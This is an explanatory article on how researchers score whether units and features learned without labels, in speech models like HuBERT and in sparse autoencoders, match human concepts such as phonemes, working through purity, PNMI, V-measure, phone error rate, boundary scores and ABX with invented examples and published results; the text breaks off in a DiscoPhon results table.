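# Measuring whether features learned without labels correspond to human concepts

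## What does it mean for a learned feature to match a human concept?

A neural network converts its input, such as a recording or a sentence, into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its output from them. Many networks are now trained without labels for the sounds, objects or ideas in their inputs. Patterns still form in the activations, and some of them seem to correspond to human categories, such as a vowel or a famous bridge. To measure how well they correspond, researchers take a list of human categories, mark where each one occurs in a body of data, and compare the marks with the patterns. The result depends first on what the researchers mean by "match", and then on what they count as a pattern and whose list they use.

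### From activations to units and features

Learning without labels needs a task that the raw data can supply. In *HuBERT*, Hsu, Bolte and colleagues hid stretches of recorded speech from a network and trained it to predict what belonged in the gaps. The network, also called HuBERT, first turns the sound wave into one vector (a list of numbers) for each 20-millisecond slice of audio, known as a frame. Training picks 8% of the frames at random and masks a run of ten frames from each, so a gap usually lasts at least a fifth of a second. The network must predict a code number for each hidden frame using only the surrounding speech, and no stage of the process uses transcripts.

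The code numbers come from k-means clustering, a standard way of sorting vectors into groups. The researcher chooses the number of groups, k, and the algorithm places k points among the vectors. It assigns each vector to the nearest point, moves each point to the average of its vectors, and repeats these two steps until little changes. For the first round of training, Hsu and colleagues sorted simple acoustic measurements of each frame into 100 groups. They then sorted the activations of the resulting network into 500 groups and trained again on those codes. The same procedure can turn any new recording into a string of codes, fifty a second, and each code is a unit. A unit such as number 212 has no name or description, so someone has to check whether it corresponds to anything a linguist would recognise.

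K-means gives each frame exactly one unit. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) allows several patterns to be present at once. It is a second, simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the network they want to study. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by the company Anthropic. For each token (a word or a piece of one), the SAE's encoder computes a strength for every feature in a large dictionary and sets negative values to zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation vector x from those strengths:

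x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i, dᵢ is its direction in activation space, and b is a constant. Training penalises the error in the rebuilt vector and the total strength of the features, and the second penalty drives most strengths to zero. The largest dictionary had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active per token. One feature in this dictionary responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. The rebuilt vectors accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the features may miss a fair part of what the layer held.

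### Why speech is a good test case

The p of "pin" comes with a puff of air, called aspiration, and linguists write it [pʰ]. The p of "spin" has no puff, and they write it [p]. These are two phones, or speech sounds as people produce them. No two English words differ only in which p they contain, so English has a single phoneme here, /p/. A phoneme is a category of sounds that distinguishes words in one language, and the variant phones within it are its allophones. The University of Munich's *Thai* page lists pâː, "aunt", and pʰâː, "cloth", which differ only in aspiration, so Thai has two phonemes where English has one. *AlloVera* (Mortensen, Li and colleagues, 2020), a database of phonemes and their allophones in 14 languages, records two phonemes for Mandarin as well. A speech model with one unit for [pʰ] and another for [p] would match the Thai and Mandarin phonemes but split English /p/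 in two.

Linguists assign each language a closed list of phonemes, called its inventory. *DiscoPhon* (Poli, Khentout and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for discovering phonemes from unlabelled speech, uses inventories for twelve languages, from 27 phonemes in Turkish to 42 in Japanese and Mandarin. Because the list is fixed in advance, a researcher cannot score only the categories that turned up in the network and ignore the rest. Text has no comparable list of concepts, and Templeton and colleagues remark that it is hard even to measure rigorously how far a concept is present in a passage.

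A phoneme list still depends on the analysis of whoever compiled it. Mortensen and colleagues count 30 phonemes in Japanese, while DiscoPhon has 42, with separate entries for long vowels and long consonants. Poli and colleagues themselves say that linguists find it hard to settle the number of phonemes in a language because of a long tail of allophones and borderline cases.

An inventory is only useful for scoring if the recordings are labelled, and labelling hours of speech by hand at fifty frames per second would take too long. Forced alignment labels them automatically. The aligner takes a recording and its transcript, and looks up each word of the transcript in a pronunciation dictionary to get a sequence of phonemes. An acoustic model, which describes statistically how each phone sounds, then finds the stretch of audio that best fits each phoneme in turn. Each frame gets the label of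 the stretch it falls in.

The most widely used tool is the Montreal Forced Aligner. Its developers, McAuliffe, Gunter and colleagues, report mean boundary errors below 15 milliseconds, less than one frame, on English, Japanese and Korean test data in *Montreal Forced Aligner and the state of speech-to-text alignment in 2026* (2026). Human labellers also disagree about boundaries. *Where Words Begin and End* (2026) reports that the four transcribers of Buckeye, a collection of conversational English, placed 79% of their phone boundaries within 20 milliseconds of one another. So a label in the middle of a long vowel is fairly reliable, but one at the edge of a sound may be off by a frame. The dictionary also introduces errors. Poli and colleagues warn that their labels reflect canonical pronunciations, so a sound that a speaker drops or alters may still get the textbook label.

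Speech researchers have made this kind of measurement for years, using phoneme inventories and aligned recordings. In *Self-supervised language learning from raw audio*, Dunbar, Hamilakis and Dupoux (2022) review six editions of the Zero Resource Speech Challenge, a competition that began in 2015 and asks for speech systems built without any text. They ask that a system's representations distinguish words such as "fly" and "fry", as phonemes do, but the units don't have to look like phonemes. Poli and colleagues set a stricter goal, that the units correspond one-to-one with the phonemes in the inventory. The looser goal suits an engineer who wants a working speech system, but a linguist documenting an unwritten language needs the stricter one because they are trying to discover the inventory.

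### Three claims behind one word

Someone who says that a network has learned the phoneme /p/ may mean that a simple classifier, given all the activations at once, can tell /p/ from other sounds. They may mean that a single unit or feature is on when the phoneme is present and off when it is absent. Or they may mean that the network uses that feature as /p/, so that later computation in the network depends on the feature in the way one would expect if it stood for the phoneme.

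Researchers test recoverability with a probe, a small classifier trained on human labels to read the activations. In *Probing self-supervised speech models for phonetic and phonemic information* (2023), Martin, Gauthier and colleagues did this for HuBERT with words like "peak", "speak" and "beak". The p in "speak" is unaspirated and sounds close to the b in "beak". They trained one probe to group the words by phoneme, with "peak" and "speak" together and "beak" apart, and another to group them by sound, with "speak" and "beak" together and "peak" apart. A probe could succeed at the phoneme task just by detecting the s in "speak", so they added a third group of sounds that also follow an s and trained the probes to keep that group separate.

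Both probes scored almost perfectly on HuBERT's middle layers, but results from the comparison networks weaken the evidence that HuBERT represents phonemes as well as phones. A HuBERT trained only on non-speech audio also reached ceiling performance in its middle layers, and an untrained one with random weights still scored above chance. An activation vector in the standard HuBERT has 768 numbers, and a probe trained with labels can often find some combination of them that works. Similarly, Dunbar and colleagues avoid trained classifiers in their challenge because a good result might be due to the classifier and not the system under test.

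A distinction can also be easy to recover from the whole activation vector but harder to recover from the discrete units. In Mandarin, syllables with the same consonants and vowels mean different things when their pitch pattern, or tone, differs. In *Lexical Tone is Hard to Quantize*, Osakuade and King (2026) trained probes to identify each vowel and its tone from the activations of a HuBERT model trained on Mandarin. The probes' F1 scores, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, were 0.99 for the vowel and 0.94 for the tone. Osakuade and King then sorted the frames into 500 k-means units, replaced each activation vector with the centre of its cluster, and trained new probes. These still scored 0.99 for the vowel, but only 0.70 for the tone.

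Adding units improved the tone score only slowly. Going from 1,000 to 5,000 units raised it from 0.80 to 0.87, and even with 10,000 it stayed below the score for the raw activations. Osakuade and King attribute this to vowels and consonants accounting for much more of the variation among activation vectors than tones do. K-means groups vectors by distance, so its clusters mostly capture the larger differences. As evidence, they clustered the vowels coarsely, subtracted each cluster's centre from the activations, and clustered what was left. With the same total of 500 codes, the tone score rose to 0.79.

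Even the 0.70 probably overstates what the individual units encode, since the probe could read the whole sequence of units across a vowel. A score against a phoneme list might also miss the loss of tone. The 42 Mandarin phonemes in DiscoPhon include no tones, and AlloVera leaves tone out too, so units could discard Mandarin tone entirely without lowering their score on either list.

Templeton and colleagues try to establish two claims about each feature they interpret. The first is specificity, meaning that the concept is reliably present in the text when the feature is on. The second is influence on behaviour, meaning that the model's output changes in a relevant way when they change the feature's strength by hand. A feature could be perfectly specific and still have no influence if nothing later in the network depended on it.

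Templeton and colleagues found features that steer the model in line with their interpretations, which is better evidence than any correlation. But it doesn't show that the model relies on the feature as that concept when nobody intervenes, and they say they lack rigorous methods for judging whether their features faithfully capture the model's computations. They are also cautious about their features for lying and deception, because a model can represent lies without telling any.

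### The table of counts

Most scores address tracking, and most start from one table. Each column is a unit, each row is a human category, and each cell holds the number of frames that carry both labels. Hsu and colleagues divide every cell by the total number of frames, which turns the counts into probabilities that add up to one. Here is an invented example with 1,000 frames of English, three phonemes and three units:

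| | Unit 7 | Unit 12 | Unit 31 | All units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| /p/ | 200 | 90 | 10 | 300 |
| /b/ | 10 | 180 | 10 | 200 |
| /iː/ (as in "peak") | 10 | 10 | 480 | 500 |
| All phonemes | 220 | 280 | 500 | 1,000 |

Unit 31 is easy to interpret, since 480 of its 500 frames are the vowel. Unit 7 looks like aspirated p. Unit 12 seems to group the stops without aspiration (the p of "speak" and the b of "beak"), and only 180 of its 280 frames belong to its most common phoneme. The row for /p/ shows that no single unit covers the phoneme, since two thirds of its frames fall under unit 7 and most of the rest under unit 12.

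Suppose someone relabels these frames with Thai categories, putting aspirated p in one row and the unaspirated sounds of "speak" and "beak" together in another. If the 90 frames of /p/ under unit 12 are all unaspirated, 270 of that unit's 280 frames now share a label, so the units match much better even though they haven't changed.

Features from a sparse autoencoder are harder to fit into the table. They vary in strength, so the researcher must first choose a threshold above which a feature counts as on. Hundreds can be on for one token, so the same token is counted in many columns and the column totals no longer add up to the number of tokens. With any kind of unit, the table records only what occurs together. It leaves out the order of the frames and the distances between units, and because it is made without intervening on the network, it cannot show whether the network uses a feature.

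This leaves open how to turn such a table into a score, whether different scores agree, and what happens to them when several units share a category, the language changes, the features come from a vision or language model, or a random network does nearly as well. It also leaves open what a good score would imply about ontology identification, the problem of finding what in an AI system's own model of the world corresponds to the concepts people care about.

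## How are speech units scored against a list of phonemes?

Forced alignment gives every frame a phoneme label. The researcher then pairs each label with the frame's unit and fills in the table of counts. Phone purity, cluster purity, phone-normalized mutual information (PNMI) and V-measure are calculated from that table. Phone error rate and the boundary scores also depend on the order of the frames. ABX error is calculated from distances between stretches of speech, without the table.

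### From a recording to a table

Take an invented recording of 100 frames, or two seconds, in a language with only three phonemes, /a/, /i/ and /s/. K-means has sorted the frames into four units, u1 to u4. Here are 15 consecutive frames after alignment:

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoneme | s | s | s | s | a | a | a | a | a | a | i | i | i | i | i |
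| Unit | u4 | u4 | u4 | u4 | u1 | u1 | u3 | u2 | u2 | u2 | u3 | u3 | u3 | u3 | u3 |

Frame 1 adds one to the cell for /s/ and u4, frame 5 adds one to the cell for /a/ and u1, and so on. After all 100 frames the counts are:

| | u1 | u2 | u3 | u4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| /a/ | 30 | 18 | 2 | 0 | 50 |
| /i/ | 0 | 2 | 26 | 2 | 30 |
| /s/ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 30 | 20 | 28 | 22 | 100 |

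Real recordings also contain pauses, and the DiscoPhon benchmark of Poli and colleagues treats silence as an extra category alongside the phonemes. In the formulas below, p(i, j) is the share of all frames that have phoneme i and unit j, so p(/a/, u1) is 30/100, or 0.30.

### Phone purity and cluster purity

For phone purity, find the largest count in each column, add these up, and divide by the number of frames:

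phone purity = Σⱼ maxᵢ p(i, j) = (30 + 18 + 26 + 20) / 100 = 0.94

Here maxᵢ picks the most common phoneme for each unit, and Σⱼ adds up the results for all units. Hsu and colleagues interpret the score as the accuracy of a transcription that replaces every unit with its most common phoneme. In this example, u1 and u2 become /a/, u3 becomes /i/ and u4 becomes /s/, which labels 94 of the 100 frames correctly. The true labels determine the replacements, so no other fixed replacement of units by phonemes could do better on these frames.

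The lowest possible phone purity here is 0.50, which makes the 0.94 look less impressive. Half the frames are /a/, so a model that put every frame in one unit would still score 0.50.

Cluster purity works along the rows. Find the unit that covers the most frames of each phoneme, add up those counts, and divide:

cluster purity = Σᵢ maxⱼ p(i, j) = (30 + 26 + 20) / 100 = 0.76

The 18 frames of /a/ under u2 cause most of the difference. They count towards phone purity, since /a/ is the most common phoneme in u2, but not towards cluster purity, since u1 is the most common unit for /a/. A model with a single unit would get a perfect cluster purity of 1 without separating any sounds, so cluster purity is useful only alongside phone purity. Both measures also depend on the number of units.

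*A Simple HMM with Self-Supervised Representations for Phone Segmentation* (2024) uses both scores to compare ways of forming units from HuBERT and a similar model, wav2vec 2.0. Ordinary k-means assigns each frame to a unit without considering neighbouring frames. Adding a constraint that groups frames into segments, while keeping the same cluster centres, raised both purities in every configuration tested. This is better evidence that the units improved than a rise in phone purity alone would be.

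Purity counts only the largest cell in each column or row, so it can miss differences between clusterings. Rosenberg and Hirschberg (2007), in *V-Measure*, call this the problem of matching. A unit that is 60% /a/ has the same purity whether the other 40% is all /i/ or a mixture of ten phonemes, although it is much more informative in the first case. The next two scores use every cell.

### PNMI and V-measure

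PNMI is based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If someone picks a frame at random from the example and has no other information, their uncertainty about its phoneme is

H(phoneme) = −Σᵢ p(i) log₂ p(i)

= 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.737 + 0.2 × 2.322 = 1.485 bits

where p(i) is phoneme i's share of the frames. Now suppose they are told the unit. If it is u1, the phoneme must be /a/ and no uncertainty remains. If it is u2, the phoneme is /a/ with probability 0.9 and /i/ with probability 0.1, which leaves 0.469 bits. Repeating this for each unit, and weighting by how common the unit is, gives the average uncertainty that remains:

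| Unit | Share of frames | Phonemes | Entropy (bits) | Share × entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | 0.30 | 30 /a/ | 0 | 0 |
| u2 | 0.20 | 18 /a/, 2 /i/ | 0.469 | 0.0938 |
| u3 | 0.28 | 2 /a/, 26 /i/ | 0.371 | 0.1039 |
| u4 | 0.22 | 2 /i/, 20 /s/ | 0.439 | 0.0967 |
| All | 1.00 | | | 0.2944 |

PNMI is the fraction of the original uncertainty that has gone:

PNMI = 1 − H(phoneme | unit) / H(phoneme) = 1 − 0.294 / 1.485 ≈ 0.80

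The single-unit model, which still had a phone purity of 0.50, gets a PNMI of 0 because knowing the unit tells nobody anything. At the other end, a score of 1 means that the unit always determines the phoneme. It doesn't mean that the phoneme determines the unit: /a/ could be divided among twenty units and PNMI could still be 1. (Anyone who implements the score from the HuBERT paper should know that one version of its formula lacks a minus sign in the denominator. Poli and colleagues print it correctly.)

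Rosenberg and Hirschberg had already defined the same quantity in 2007, under the name homogeneity, for scoring any clustering against known classes. They paired it with completeness, which swaps the roles of unit and phoneme and falls when a phoneme is spread over several units:

completeness = 1 − H(unit | phoneme) / H(unit)

In the example, the uncertainty about the unit starts at 1.980 bits. It falls to 1.159 bits when the phoneme is known to be /a/, to 0.700 when it is /i/, and to zero when it is /s/, because all 20 /s/ frames are in u4. The weighted average is 0.5 × 1.159 + 0.3 × 0.700 = 0.789 bits, so completeness is 1 − 0.789/1.980, or about 0.60. Most of the loss comes from /a/, which is split between u1 and u2.

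V-measure is the harmonic mean of homogeneity (h) and completeness (c), an average that stays close to the lower of the two:

V = 2hc / (h + c) = (2 × 0.80 × 0.60) / (0.80 + 0.60) ≈ 0.69

A more general version has a weight, β, for researchers who care more about one of the two:

V = (1 + β)hc / (βh + c)

Values of β above 1 give more weight to completeness. Rosenberg and Hirschberg illustrate V-measure's advantage over matching with two invented clusterings. A score based only on the best-matched clusters rates the two equal, but the leftover items are more mixed in one of them. V-measure gives that one 0.14 and the other 0.39.

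### How HuBERT's clusters scored

HuBERT learns by predicting cluster codes. In 2021, Hsu and colleagues used phone purity, cluster purity and PNMI to find out whether better codes would make a better model. They compared codes from different stages of training with phoneme labels from a forced alignment of LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobook recordings.

The first round of codes came from clustering mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a compact description of the sound spectrum. These clusters matched the phonemes poorly. With 100 clusters, phone purity was 0.335, cluster purity 0.099 and PNMI 0.255. With 500 clusters, phone purity rose slightly to 0.356 and PNMI rose to 0.287, but cluster purity fell to 0.031.

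Clusters of HuBERT's own activations did much better. Hsu and colleagues also trained new models on each set of codes, adapted them to speech recognition with ten hours of transcribed speech, and measured the word error rate on a harder part of LibriSpeech:

| Codes that the model learned to predict | Number of units | PNMI | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters of MFCCs | 100 | 0.243 | 17.86% |
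| Clusters of MFCCs | 500 | 0.276 | 18.40% |
| Clusters of layer 6, first round of training | 500 | 0.637 | 11.91% |
| Clusters of layer 9, second round of training | 500 | 0.704 | 10.75% |
| Labels from a supervised speech recogniser | 8,976 | 0.809 | 10.38% |

Large improvements in PNMI came with large improvements in recognition, which is some evidence that the score captures something useful. Small improvements were a less reliable sign, since going from 100 to 500 MFCC clusters raised PNMI but made recognition slightly worse. Even the supervised labels scored well below 1, perhaps because they come from a model of letters, and English spelling is a poor guide to pronunciation.

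The scores also varied by layer. In the standard twelve-layer HuBERT, after the first round of training, clusters from around the sixth layer matched phonemes best, and those from the last few layers matched much worse. After the second round, the match generally improved with depth. Hsu and colleagues suggest that the last layers of the first-round model had learned to imitate the poor MFCC codes it was trained to predict. The second-round model's best layer beat the first-round model's best layer on phone purity and PNMI but was slightly worse on cluster purity.

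K-means starts from random points, so some of these differences could be due to chance. Hsu and colleagues checked this by running it ten times for each of several settings. The standard deviation of PNMI was never above 0.012, and using 100 hours of speech instead of one to fit the clusters added at most 0.012. Changing the evaluation had a bigger effect than either, as 500 clusters of the first model's sixth layer had a PNMI of about 0.68 in this check, against 0.637 in the table above. A difference of a few hundredths between PNMI scores from separate evaluations is therefore weak evidence that one set of units is better.

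### Phone errors and boundaries

Shuffling the 100 frames would not change the table of counts or any of the scores so far. But a linguist who wants a transcription needs the phonemes in the right order, without extra ones. Another reason to look beyond PNMI, according to Poli and colleagues, is that it depends on the accuracy of the alignment. A unit that changes one frame before the labelled boundary lowers PNMI even if the sequence of sounds is right.

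To calculate phone error rate (PER), the researcher first replaces each unit with a phoneme, here the commonest one for that unit, and merges runs of the same phoneme. They then count the smallest number of edits that would turn the result into the true sequence:

PER = (insertions + deletions + substitutions) / number of phonemes in the true sequence

An insertion is an extra phoneme, a deletion is a missing one, and a substitution is one phoneme in place of another. In the 15 frames above, the true sequence is /s a i/. The units give four frames of /s/, two of /a/, one of /i/, three of /a/ and five of /i/, which merge into /s a i a i/. The switch from u1 to u2 has no effect because both stand for /a/, but the stray u3 in frame 7 adds two phonemes. These two insertions, divided by the three phonemes in the true sequence, give a PER of 67%, even though 14 of the 15 frames have the right label.

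One more stray frame can push the PER past 100%. If frame 13 had been u4 instead of u3, the sequence would have been /s a i a i s i/, with four insertions and a PER of 133%. *A Simple HMM* describes phone purity as reflecting the phone error rate when each cluster counts as a phone, but that holds only if the units don't switch for stray frames like this, and they often do. In one of Poli and colleagues' baseline models, insertions made up 58% of errors before any training on the language in question and 69% afterwards. The training mostly reduced substitutions.

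Boundary scores test where the model places the changes between phonemes and ignore which phonemes they are. The usual method puts a window of 20 milliseconds either side of each true boundary. A window that contains at least one predicted boundary is a hit, and any further predictions count as insertions. Precision is the share of predicted boundaries that are hits, recall is the share of true boundaries that the model found, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

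F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the 15 frames, the true boundaries are at 80 and 200 milliseconds. The phoneme assigned to the units changes at 80, 120, 140 and 200 milliseconds. Both true boundaries are predicted, so recall is 1. Only two of the four predicted boundaries are correct, so precision is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67.

Räsänen, Laine and Altosaar (2009), in *An Improved Speech Segmentation Quality Measure*, found two problems with this method. When two true boundaries are less than 40 milliseconds apart, their windows overlap, and researchers had rarely said how they scored a prediction that fell into both. In TIMIT, a standard collection of labelled English speech, overlap affects 21.9% of boundaries, and the choice of treatment could change results by up to 5%. Räsänen and colleagues proposed cutting overlapping windows at the midpoint, and DiscoPhon follows this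 rule.

The other problem is that phoneme boundaries are so close together that the windows cover 45% of the audio in TIMIT, so a randomly placed boundary has a good chance of being a hit. Räsänen and colleagues generated random boundaries and found that the hit rate rose as they added more. It rose about as steeply as it did for published algorithms that predicted more boundaries, so some apparent progress may have come from over-segmentation. F1 doesn't penalise the extra boundaries enough to reveal this.

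The R-value compares a segmentation with an ideal of 100% hit rate (HR) and 0% over-segmentation (OS). OS is the percentage by which the number of predicted boundaries exceeds the number of true ones.

r₁ = √((100 − HR)² + OS²)

r₂ = (−OS + HR − 100) / √2

R = 1 − (|r₁| + |r₂|) / 200

On a graph of hit rate (HR) against over-segmentation (OS), r₁ is a result's distance from the ideal point, and r₂ is its signed distance from the line on which every predicted boundary is correct. A perfect segmentation has an R-value of 1. In the example, HR is 100, and OS is 100 because there are four predicted boundaries and two true ones. So r₁ is 100, r₂ is −70.7, and R is 1 − (100 + 70.7)/200, or about 0.15. With the second stray frame there would be six predictions. F1 would drop only to 0.50, but R would fall to −0.71. R-values can be negative, and some in DiscoPhon's results are.

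### ABX error

The phone and boundary scores above need a rule that turns units into phonemes. ABX doesn't need one, because it tests whether the model represents two examples of the same sound sequence as more alike than examples of different ones. It comes from psychology experiments in which people hear sounds A and B and decide which one a third sound, X, matches.

In speech research, a trial typically uses three-phoneme stretches that differ only in the middle phoneme. Let A be a recording of /beg/, B a recording of /bag/, and X another recording of /beg/. The researcher calculates the distance from the model's representation of X to its representations of A and B. The trial is a success if X is closer to A than to B, and a tie counts as half a success.

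D = [number of trials with d(a, x) < d(b, x) + ½ × number of trials with d(a, x) = d(b, x)] / number of trials

ABX error = 1 − D

Lower error is better, and random decisions would give 50% (*Exploiting Cross-Lingual Knowledge in Unsupervised Acoustic Modeling for Low-Resource Languages*, 2020). Since /beg/ might be easier to recognise than /bag/, the researcher also runs the trials with X as a /bag/ and averages the two results.

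Two recordings of /beg/ seldom have the same number of frames, so the researcher aligns them with dynamic time warping. This compares every frame of one recording with every frame of the other, then matches frames in order from start to finish so that the total difference between them is as small as possible. One frame can match several if a speaker lingers on a sound. The distance d is the average difference between the matched frames. For vectors, that difference is usually based on the angle between them.

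In the within-speaker version, the same person speaks in all three recordings. In the across-speaker version, one person says A and B and someone else says X, so a model that mostly represents voices will do badly. Versteegh, Thiollière and colleagues (2015), in *The Zero Resource Speech Challenge 2015*, tested plain MFCCs on conversational English and found an error of 15.6% within speakers and 28.1% across them. They averaged the scores first over speakers, then over contexts such as /b_g/ and /r_d/, and finally over pairs of middle phonemes, so that common pairs wouldn't dominate.

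The researcher uses human labels in ABX only to pick out the stretches of /beg/ and /bag/. The calculation then compares recordings with one another without matching any unit to /e/, so it works even on a model that has only vectors and no units. For the same reason, a linguist can't tell from a low error which unit is which phoneme, or how many phonemes the language has.

ABX can also be applied to discrete units, and the 100 frames show what happens. To keep the sums short, treat single frames as the recordings, and let the distance be 0 if two frames share a unit and 1 if they don't. Draw A and X from the frames of /a/ and B from those of /i/. The chance that A and X share a unit is (30 × 29 + 18 × 17 + 2 × 1) / (50 × 49), or 0.481. The chance that B and X do is (18 × 2 + 2 × 26) / (50 × 30), or 0.059. With distances of only 0 and 1, the formula for D reduces to

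D = ½ + ½ × (0.481 − 0.059) = 0.711

When X comes from /i/, D is 0.847. The average is 0.779, which is an ABX error of 22%. The error for /a/ and /s/ is 13%, even though the two phonemes never share a unit. This is because two frames of /a/ are often in different units, u1 and u2. A is then no closer to X than B is, so the trial is a tie. On the original vectors the error could be much lower, because the frames in u1 and u2 might lie close together. Poli and colleagues describe the same strictness for real stretches of speech, where two examples of /beg/ have to produce the same sequence of discrete units.

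The choice of software can also affect the scores. In *fastabx*, Poli, Chemla and Dupoux (2025) found that a widely used earlier program, distributed with the Libri-Light speech collection, had always left out the last frame of each stretch. Their own program can optionally reproduce the mistake so that researchers can compare new results with old ones.

### The Zero Resource Speech Challenges

*Evaluating speech features with the Minimal-Pair ABX task* (Schatz, Peddinti and colleagues, 2013) introduced the ABX task for speech and used it to compare ways of processing sound before recognition. The recordings were isolated syllables from 20 American speakers, and a trial testing phonemes across speakers might pair one person's "ba" and "ga" with another's "ba". Standard MFCCs had error rates of 17.8% for phonemes across speakers, 13.7% for phonemes across contexts ("ba" and "ga" against "gu")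 and 17.7% for speakers across phonemes. One filtering step reduced the error for phonemes across speakers to 16.7% but raised the error for identifying speakers to 21%, so ABX could show which information a change kept and which it removed.

Two years later, the first Zero Resource Speech Challenge took up the task. Versteegh and colleagues were inspired by infants, who learn much about the sounds of their language in their first year. They also hoped that systems that learn without labels would help with languages that have few transcribed recordings. Entrants received about five hours of conversational English and two and a half hours of Xitsonga, a Bantu language of southern Africa, with no labels except who was speaking and when. They submitted representations of speech sounds in one track and recurring fragments that might be words in the other.

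Another reason to use ABX was that entrants could submit discrete codes, probabilities or vectors of any length. A classifier that suited one format might have been unfair to another, whereas ABX needed only a distance measure. For reference, Versteegh and colleagues also scored a conventional speech recogniser trained on labelled data. Its across-speaker error was 16.0% on English and 4.5% on Xitsonga, where plain MFCCs had 33.8%. They attributed the difference between the languages to speaking style, since the Xitsonga speakers were reading aloud and the English speakers were having conversations.

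*The Zero Resource Speech Challenge 2017* (Dunbar, Cao and colleagues, 2017) tested whether methods would carry over to languages their developers had not seen. It let entrants tune their systems on English, French and Mandarin, then scored them on German and Wolof, whose identity had been kept secret. All the test speakers were new. With ten-second clips, the best system without labels had an across-speaker error of 10.0% in both test languages, compared with 27.3% for MFCCs in German and 29.5% in Wolof. The supervised recogniser did slightly worse than that system in German, at 10.5%, but far better in Wolof, at 3.6%.

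By the time Dunbar and colleagues reviewed the series in 2022, it had received 115 submissions from 29 teams and had grown to four tasks:

- discovering sound units, scored with ABX
- discovering words
- turning speech into discrete units and back into speech in a different voice
- learning a language model from audio, with tests such as telling "brick" from the non-word "blick"

Systems had improved most on the sound-unit task. Early winners grouped short slices of sound by similarity. From 2020, models that predict missing or upcoming speech, such as HuBERT, did far better, and one HuBERT-based entry reached an across-speaker error of 3.83% on clear audiobook recordings. The test data had changed since 2015, so this figure isn't directly comparable with those for conversational English, but easier recordings alone can't explain such a large improvement. Dunbar and colleagues caution that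 the newer models were also larger and had much more training data, so it was still uncertain how much prediction itself contributed.

Results on the other tasks were mixed. Some systems that converted speech to units and back produced better speech than a reference system based on text, but their units carried about four to eight times as much information per second as phonemes or text. Systems for finding words still did poorly. The same word could become many different strings of units, depending on who said it and how fast. On tests where guessing would score 50%, language models trained on the units picked the real word from a pair about 80% of the time but the grammatical sentence only about 60% of the time.

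Dunbar and colleagues concluded that the discovered units were acoustic events shorter than phonemes. A phoneme lasts around 70 milliseconds on average, but most systems described speech in slices of about 10 milliseconds and did not model how long a sound lasts. A single vowel could therefore produce several units in a row.

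## What changes when several units may count as one phoneme?

A model may represent a vowel as several units in a row, and it may also use one unit for the vowel after /s/ and another after /m/. In scoring, a many-to-one mapping lets all of these units count as that vowel, while a one-to-one mapping accepts a single unit for each phoneme and treats the rest as errors.

### Two rules for naming the units

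Poli and colleagues define both rules from the shares p(i, j) in the table of counts. Under the many-to-one rule, each unit stands for its most common phoneme:

A(j) = the phoneme i with the largest p(i, j)

Each unit gets its phoneme independently of the other units, so fifty units may stand for /a/, and a rare phoneme may end up with none. Phone purity is the share of frames that this rule labels correctly.

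Under the one-to-one rule, no two units may share a phoneme, so the scorer has to consider all the units together and find the pairing with the largest total:

choose A to maximise Σⱼ p(A(j), j), where A gives each unit a different phoneme

Mathematicians call this the linear assignment problem. With three phonemes and four units there are only 24 possible pairings, and someone could try them all. With 40 of each, the number of pairings has 48 digits, but standard algorithms find the best one without listing them. In the 100-frame example, the two rules give these results:

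| Unit | Frames in the unit | Many-to-one | Correct | One-to-one | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | 30 /a/ | /a/ | 30 | /a/ | 30 |
| u2 | 18 /a/, 2 /i/ | /a/ | 18 | left over | 0 |
| u3 | 2 /a/, 26 /i/ | /i/ | 26 | /i/ | 26 |
| u4 | 2 /i/, 20 /s/ | /s/ | 20 | /s/ | 20 |
| All | 100 | | 94 | | 76 |

The whole difference comes from u2, which is fairly pure but can't be matched to /a/ because u1 already is. The one-to-one result equals the cluster purity, 0.76, because each phoneme has a different most common unit. If two phonemes shared the same most common unit, one of them would have to be matched to another unit, and the result would fall below the cluster purity. The one-to-one result can never be higher than either purity.

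Both rules use the true labels, but the many-to-one rule depends on them more. The one-to-one rule uses them only to name groups that the system has already formed, while the many-to-one rule also uses them to establish that u1 and u2 belong together. Nothing in the model's output shows this. A linguist studying an unwritten language has no such labels and would need some other way to discover that the two units are one vowel.

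### DiscoPhon's results under each rule

The DiscoPhon benchmark, which Poli and colleagues published in March 2026, has a track for each rule. Entrants develop their systems on German, Swahili, Tamil, Thai, Turkish and Ukrainian, and the final test is on Basque, English, French, Japanese, Mandarin and Wolof. For each language they get ten hours of people reading aloud, without transcripts. Another two hours for development and two for testing come with phoneme labels. No speaker appears in more than one of these sets.

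In the many-to-one track, a system sorts speech into 256 units, a number that Poli and colleagues chose arbitrarily. In the one-to-one track, they tell entrants how many phonemes the language has, and the system must produce that many units plus one for silence, which makes 28 for Turkish and 43 for Japanese.

Systems must not have been trained on any of the twelve languages, which rules out every model pretrained on English, including the original HuBERT. Poli and colleagues therefore trained four baselines, one for each combination of two networks, HuBERT and SpidR, and two audio collections, VP-20 and MMS-ulab. Both networks learn by predicting hidden stretches of speech, but SpidR forms its codes during training and needs no separate k-means step. VP-20 has 6,000 hours of speech, divided equally among its languages. MMS-ulab has 8,000 hours in 3,966 languages, half of which have less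 than ten minutes each.

Poli and colleagues scored each baseline twice. The first time, it had never heard the language in question. The second time, it had continued its training on the ten hours of unlabelled speech, a step known as finetuning. These are the averages for the six test languages:

| Baseline | Finetuned? | PNMI (256 units) | PER, many-to-one | PER, one-to-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
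| HuBERT, MMS-ulab | No | 51.1% | 126.5% | 264.8% |
| HuBERT, VP-20 | No | 49.5% | 127.0% | 196.6% |
| SpidR, MMS-ulab | No | 58.6% | 84.8% | 142.1% |
| SpidR, VP-20 | No | 58.1% | 64.5% | 120.0% |
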